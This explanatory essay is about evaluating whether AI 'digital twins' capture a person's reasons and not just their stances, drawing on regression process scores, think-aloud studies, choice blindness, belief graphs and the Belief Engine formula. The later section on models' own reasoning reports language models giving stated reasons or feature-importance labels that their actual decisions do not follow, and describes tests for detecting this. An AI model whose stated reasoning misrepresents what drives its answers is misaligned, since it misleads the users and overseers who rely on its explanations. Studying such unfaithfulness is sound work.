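support = 5 + (w₁ × safety) + (w₂ × savings) + (w₃ × privacy)

Each effect is a number of steps up or down, and each weight is the number of points one step is worth to the person. Ruth's weights are [2, 0, 1], so she cares most about safety and not at all about saving money on police. Her twin's weights are [0, 2, 1], which are closer to Marek's.

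| Plan | Safety | Savings | Privacy | Ruth's support | Twin's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put cameras on main streets | +1 | +1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Put cameras on every street | +2 | +2 | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| Remove half of the existing cameras | −1 | −1 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| Hire staff to watch the cameras live | +2 | −1 | −1 | 8 | 2 |

The twin is exactly right about three plans and off by six points on the plan to hire staff. In the other plans, safety and savings rise and fall together, so we couldn't tell from Ruth's answers which one she cares about, even with a hundred more plans like those.

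With ten possible reasons, a tester needs at least ten plans that vary the reasons independently. In practice the tester needs more, because people's answers are noisy and reasons can interact. For example, if Ruth cares about privacy only once she feels safe, a sum of separate weights won't describe her judgments.

### Estimating the weights from decisions

A long record of varied decisions makes it possible to estimate how much weight someone gives each consideration. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) did this for a court and a bank. They described each past case by a fixed list of features and estimated a weight for each feature by fitting a regression that predicted the organisation's decisions. They then had language models decide the same cases and fitted the same kind of regression to the models' decisions.

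Their process score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of weights:

process score = (β_org · β_model) / (‖β_org‖ × ‖β_model‖)

The score is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Ruth and her twin would score only 0.2, despite agreeing on three plans out of four.

The court study used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, coded for 45 features. Ten models' process scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. The bank study used historical German decisions on consumer credit, with 20 features. Five models judged a sample in which half of the applicants were good risks:

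| | Process score | Accuracy | Applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | 44.2% | 50.5% |

Weller and Barkett point out that models with very different process scores had similar accuracy, so we can't always tell from accuracy which policy a model follows. The approval rates do show very different policies. But the accuracies are similar mainly because they are all close to the 50% expected from guessing, while a regression on the same features reached 71.5%. The table therefore doesn't show models reaching the right answer for the wrong reasons. Even here, ranking the models by process score gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

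In the court study, the process score and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.85 across models and prompts. This fits the arithmetic of the camera plans, because a thousand varied cases can separate the effects of features that three similar plans cannot, so a model with the wrong weights will get some answers wrong. Answers are a poor guide to reasons when there are few of them or when they all test the same combination of features.

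Weller and Barkett also tested whether a model can adopt weights described in its prompt. When they described the court's weights, GPT-5.4-nano's process score rose from −0.21 to about 0.70. In the bank study, the same method never raised a score above 0.21. A delegate given its user's reasons in writing may therefore follow them in one field but not in another.

A process score covers only the listed features, and it describes a pattern in the decisions rather than the steps of anyone's thinking. It is also impractical for individuals. No resident will judge a thousand camera plans, so to test one person's reasoning, the tester has to ask that person for their reasons.

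### Asking for the reasons

The most direct method is the think-aloud study, which records people saying whatever comes to mind as they work on a task. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) call this concurrent reporting, as opposed to retrospective reporting, in which people describe their thinking afterwards. They also distinguish three levels of reporting by how much extra work each requires. At Level 1, people say words already in their minds. At Level 2, they put something else, such as an image, into words. At Level 3, they have to select, explain or infer. Asking people for their motives usually requires Level 3, and Ericsson and Simon warn that people may not have access to the answer at all.

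An interviewer can combine concurrent and retrospective reports by collecting the concurrent ones first. *Think-aloud interviews* (2019), a guide to studying how students reason about statistics, describes an hour-long session. The interviewer gives instructions for ten minutes, and then the student thinks aloud for about thirty minutes. The interviewer doesn't ask why the student chose an approach until the last twenty minutes, so that the questions can't influence the student's thinking during the task.

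Think-aloud studies used to be limited to a handful of people because the recordings took so long to code. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the combinations the player had considered. Two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts by hand, taking over eight hours on average. At that pace, coding all 4,947 usable transcripts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in under two hours for $74, though the human coders agreed with each other more than with any model tested.

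Thinking aloud changed performance only slightly. Participants who did so solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for a control group, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about seven seconds longer per problem, but the same problems were hard for both groups.

The method will be harder to use for opinions than for the Game of 24, where a program can check that 8 × 3 makes 24 and reject a graph that contains an impossible step. No program can check the step from "they keep the footage" to "I am less safe". People may also say little that is useful. Even with a detector that reminded quiet participants to speak, Wurgaft and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their recordings for containing nothing relevant.

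Asking people to rate reasons is the cheapest method and the easiest to score. In HugAgent, which uses this method, models predicted people's ratings of reasons less accurately than their stances. But the researcher chooses the list of reasons. Rating a reason also requires people to judge what influenced them, so it is a demanding kind of report by Ericsson and Simon's account.

### People can misreport their reasons

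All these methods assume that people know something about why they think what they think. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often don't. In their account, people explaining a choice may be judging which influences would be plausible rather than remembering what influenced them. In that case, their explanation is correct only when the real influence happens to be a plausible one.

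In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share who gave the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". However, half of those who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it anyway. Their stated reasons may well have been the real ones, but the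 study doesn't show which students they were.

The clearest lesson for testing a model comes from a study in which 152 students read part of a novel. Some read a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the story's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the description predicted almost exactly the effect that those readers reported.

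A language model can make the same kind of guess. If it knows that Ruth opposes the cameras, it can list the reasons opponents usually give, and Ruth may list them too when she explains herself. The two lists would then match even if neither described what had changed her mind. A tester should therefore also get a list from a reader who knows only Ruth's stance. The twin has learned something about Ruth's reasons only if its list is closer to hers than the reader's is.

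Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies can't show that people are never right.

### Explaining a choice nobody made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people will explain choices they didn't make. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face from each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three trials used a card trick to hand them the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some of their reasons applied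 only to the face they had rejected.

These reasons don't sound invented. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes comparisons that found no significant difference between the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices in features such as certainty, specificity and emotion. So an interviewer can't assume Ruth's explanation is accurate just because it is confident and detailed.

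People can also be misled about their own policy opinions, though they may recognise these more easily than their preferences between strangers' faces. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites later experiments in which false feedback shifted political attitudes and reversed moral positions that people had just stated. It also reports evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that people detect some swaps without saying so. If so, some participants who explained the wrong choice may have been going along with the experimenter.

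Because of this effect, a chatbot interviewing Ruth should record her thoughts before it repeats her answer to her. If it tells her that she opposes the cameras and then asks why, she may come up with reasons for the stance it has just attributed to her.

### When a report deserves trust

Ericsson and Simon reply that the errors follow a pattern. People can report what they were paying attention to, especially while it is still in short-term memory. When a researcher asks about something they never attended to, they have nothing to remember and must infer an answer. The shoppers presumably thought about the stockings, not about where each pair lay on the table, so they could only theorize about the effect of position.

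Their review also includes cases where people's reports matched their behaviour. In one learning experiment, participants wrote down their thoughts during the task, and their behaviour changed on the same trial in which they first wrote the correct rule. In another, participants described what they based their answers on, and these descriptions accounted for more than 90% of the answers. Both were laboratory tasks with a rule to find, so they are better evidence about recent thoughts than about the origins of a political opinion.

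The way a researcher asks for reasons also matters. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who could predict from patterns whether he would win a game, but said he didn't know how the patterns differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a wrong description. An interviewer should therefore accept "I don't know" as an answer.

They also don't require anyone to take reports at face value, since a report is behaviour that a theory has to explain. Some reports are harder to explain away than others. If Ruth agrees that privacy mattered to her, she may only be accepting a plausible suggestion. But if she says, unprompted, that a stranger could work out when she walks home, and later asks the city who can view the footage, her words and actions are harder to explain unless she had this thought.

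For a test of changing views, this suggests recording what Ruth says she is thinking while she reads the announcement. To answer "What are you thinking?", she describes what she is attending to at that moment, while "Why do you support cameras?" may require her to recall impressions from many years ago. Even a good recording will leave out influences she never noticed, such as how much she likes the official who made the announcement.

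How much this matters depends on what the twin is used for. A twin that forecasts Ruth's reactions needs to account for the influences that move her, including any she would deny. A delegate that speaks for her also needs the reasons she would endorse, and she is a much better authority on those reasons than on what influences her.

### Graphs of what someone believes

A list of weights leaves out how reasons lead to each other. In a 2025 position paper, Li and colleagues propose recording these links as a causal belief graph. A language model would interview a person with questions such as "What does this influence?" and turn the answers into a network. Each point is a concept, such as privacy or crime. Each arrow shows that the person thinks one concept raises or lowers another, and has a level of confidence attached.

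Their example comes from an interview about surveillance. One answer becomes the chain transparency → crime rate → public safety, and another adds an arrow from transparency to privacy. Li and colleagues then suppose that the city makes the system highly transparent and work out the effect on the rest of the graph:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of privacy concern | 0.7 | 0.3 |
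| Probability of opposing surveillance | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A graph like this shows assumptions that a prediction alone would not. Privacy concern falls by 0.4 and opposition to surveillance by 0.5. Even if everyone with the concern opposed surveillance and nobody else did, that fall could lower opposition by only 0.4, so at least a fifth of the change must come through something other than privacy concern, perhaps crime and safety. A tester could ask the person whether that is right.

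The example also shows that a graph's predictions depend heavily on how the coder turns words into arrows. The interviewer asked how surveillance might affect public safety, and the person replied, "It can reduce crime by aiding investigations with more transparency." "It" seems to mean surveillance, but the chain starts with transparency. Another coder might draw surveillance → crime rate, and then more transparency would have no effect on crime in the graph. Anyone who builds such graphs should have at least two people code some of the interviews independently, as Wurgaft and colleagues did.

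Li and colleagues suggest three measures for comparing a model with a person.

**Match of graph parts** is the similarity between the model's graph and the person's. They don't specify a formula, but one option is to divide the number of shared arrows by the number of distinct arrows across both graphs. If Ruth's graph and her twin's each have four arrows and share two, the score is 2/6, or 0.33. The shared arrows may be ones that almost everybody would draw, such as crime → safety, so the tester should also score a typical resident's graph against Ruth's.

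**Coherence** is the internal consistency of the model's reasoning. Measuring it doesn't involve the person, so a twin could score perfectly even if it reasoned nothing like them.

**Sensible response to interventions** measures whether the model's beliefs change reasonably when a hypothetical fact changes. Ruth's support fell after the announcement and Ines's rose. Both reactions are reasonable, so the measure shows whether the twin matches Ruth only if the tester compares the twin's response with hers.

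### Incoherent people

Li and colleagues want a model to reproduce how a person arrives at contradictory views and when the contradiction persists. They don't require perfect logic, which is their reply to the objection that a coherent simulation would be unrealistic because real people contradict themselves.

That is a reasonable aim, but it conflicts with their measure of coherence. If Ruth wants both lower taxes and more police, an accurate twin should express both preferences, but it would lose points for doing so. A better score would compare the twin's consistency with Ruth's and check whether they contradict themselves in the same places. The proposed graphs also exclude loops, so they can't represent a cycle in which distrust of the police makes someone avoid officers, which deepens the distrust.

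Another objection is that people often invent reasons after the fact, so a model that does the same may be imitating them well. Li and colleagues answer that human explanations, though imperfect, still draw on memory, values and beliefs about causes, while a language model's explanations do not. But Nisbett and Wilson's studies suggest that a person's explanation can have little connection to what caused the choice, and whether a given model has stable beliefs behind its words needs to be tested. A graph built from Ruth's interview may show her theory about herself rather than the causes of her choices, though it could still be useful if it predicts what she does next.

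The position paper proposes a kind of model and a way to evaluate it, with one worked example, but it doesn't report any such test. HugAgent doesn't score graphs either.

### Whether the model follows its own reasoning

A twin can also misreport its reasons. If it writes "I worry about who will see the footage, so my support is 3", that concern may not have affected its answer.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied this with poker, where a program can check each decision. At each turn, some of the models wrote down four things:

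1. their estimated chance of winning
2. the pot odds, which are the cost of staying in as a share of the pot after paying it
3. a rule, which was to fold if the chance was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the bet)
4. their decision

The models then acted, so Wang could check whether each model's decision followed from its own numbers and rule, and whether its action matched that decision.

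The action almost always matched the stated decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted its decision 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. The simpler method of searching the model's free text for phrases like "should raise" would have put Haiku's figure at 26%, but most of those contradictions weren't real. The models mentioned several options while thinking, and the search often picked the wrong one. A tester should have the model state its conclusion in a fixed format.

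The decision followed less reliably from the reasoning. In one case, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning against pot odds of 16.7%. Under its own rule it should have raised, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Haiku broke its stated rule in 11% of its decisions, and in 217 of the 218 cases it chose the more cautious action. DeepSeek broke its rule in only 3%. In a further test, instructing Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its rate of violations from 13.9% to 6.8%.

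Neither is among the strongest models today, so the rates may be out of date. The pattern is still worth looking for in digital twins. A twin of someone who enjoys risk might describe that person's reasons correctly and then give a more cautious answer than the person would. Wang suggests that something similar could happen in social simulations but doesn't test it.

Consistency doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer, because a model could settle on an answer first and write reasoning to fit. Wang cites two ways to test this. Turpin and colleagues added misleading hints to questions and found that models followed the hints without mentioning them, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students didn't mention the word pairs. Lanham and colleagues changed the written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, to see how the answer changed. A tester could do this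 with Ruth's twin by replacing "who will see the footage" with "what the storage will cost". If the twin's later answers stay the same, the written reason didn't affect them.

A model's account of how it weighs features can also mislead. In the bank study, Claude labelled an applicant's foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases. Its decisions gave that feature a relative weight of 0.15 without guidance. After Weller and Barkett described the bank's policy, the weight was only 0.03, which is hard to reconcile with the label.

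### An update rule that anyone can inspect

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating a simulated person's stance with a published formula instead of letting a language model decide it. One model extracts the arguments from each incoming message and marks each as for or against the proposal. A separate program scores the strength of each argument from 0 to 1. The formula then updates the stance, and a language model writes a reply that expresses it.

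For real people whose starting opinion is known, the formula is

L = a × L₀ + Σ pᵢ ln(1 + u × sᵢ)

L₀ is the starting opinion on a scale where 0 is neutral. Each argument has a direction pᵢ (+1 or −1) and a strength sᵢ. Uptake, u, controls how much new arguments count, and anchoring, a, controls how much the starting opinion counts. A final step converts L to a stance between −1 (opposed) and +1 (in favour):

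S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

Suppose someone starts with L₀ = 1.5, which is a stance of 0.64, and hears three arguments against the cameras, each with a strength of 0.8. Here are two possible settings:

| | Start | After one argument | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring 1, uptake 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Anchoring 0.57, uptake 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Both settings end at the same stance, so a final answer can't show which one describes the person. Yang and colleagues looked for pairs of settings like this in the records of 2,441 participants in the DEBATE conversations and found one for 958 of them, or 39%. In most of these pairs, the two paths differed by at least 0.2 at some point. Asking people for their view after each argument would help to choose between the settings. So would comparing opening stances, since the setting with lower anchoring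 implies 0.40 for someone who reported 0.64.

The system makes the model's reasons visible, because anyone can trace a change in stance to particular arguments. This doesn't show whether the person follows the same formula. To test that, Yang and colleagues fed the formula the arguments that 2,495 DEBATE participants had received and compared its final stances with the participants' actual ones. The table gives root-mean-square errors on the scale from −1 to +1.

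| | People | No-change guess | Belief Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.466 |
| Moved the way the arguments pointed | 542 | 0.718 | 0.395 |
| Moved the opposite way | 400 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Didn't move | 1,379 | 0 | 0.006 |

(The other 174 people moved after hearing arguments that were weak or balanced.)

Yang and colleagues sorted people into groups by how their opinions had changed and gave each group its own settings. The large improvement for people who followed the arguments is therefore not a forecast, because the method needs to know in advance how each person's opinion changed, as they acknowledge. Across all participants, the error is only about 5% lower than from predicting no change. Some of that gain may be unrelated to the arguments. The best overall fit used moderate anchoring, and any anchoring value below 1 pulls starting opinions towards neutral,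 as regression to the mean would. The study has no baseline that makes only this adjustment.

Of the 942 people who moved after hearing arguments that leaned clearly one way, 58% moved in that direction, which is not much better than chance. One possible explanation is that the system marks an argument as for or against the proposal regardless of who hears it. Whichever way it marked the announcement about footage, either Ruth or Ines would seem to move against the evidence.

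Yang and colleagues note that their rule reflects the researchers' choices, and they don't claim to have found how people think. They also note that a simpler rule, which added up the arguments without the logarithms, fitted the DEBATE participants about as well. A formula can be fully open to inspection without describing how any participant reasoned.

### Questions that separate the reasons

A tester can use the logic of the four camera plans to check a reason directly. Suppose Ruth's support fell from 7 to 3 after the announcement, and her twin predicted the fall. Here are three reasons that would explain it, with what each implies about two further announcements:

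| Why support fell | The city gets free storage | Only a judge can unlock the footage |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could trace her movements | No change | Support rises |
| Years of storage cost too much | Support rises | No change |
| She distrusts whatever the council announces | No change | No change |

Each reason predicts a different pair of answers. The tester writes down these predictions, then presents both announcements to Ruth and the twin separately. If Ruth says she fears being traced but her support rises only when storage becomes free, her explanation was probably incomplete. If the twin gives the same reason as Ruth but responds differently to the announcements, it has learned to repeat her explanation but not what changes her support.

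The test also needs two standard controls. In the first, a twin gets Ruth's real ratings of 7 and 3 but another resident's reasons, and it should predict her next answers less well than a twin with her own reasons. In the second, Ruth answers again after an announcement unrelated to cameras. If a twin passes, the tester can rule out the other reasons in the table, but not any that the tester failed to think of.
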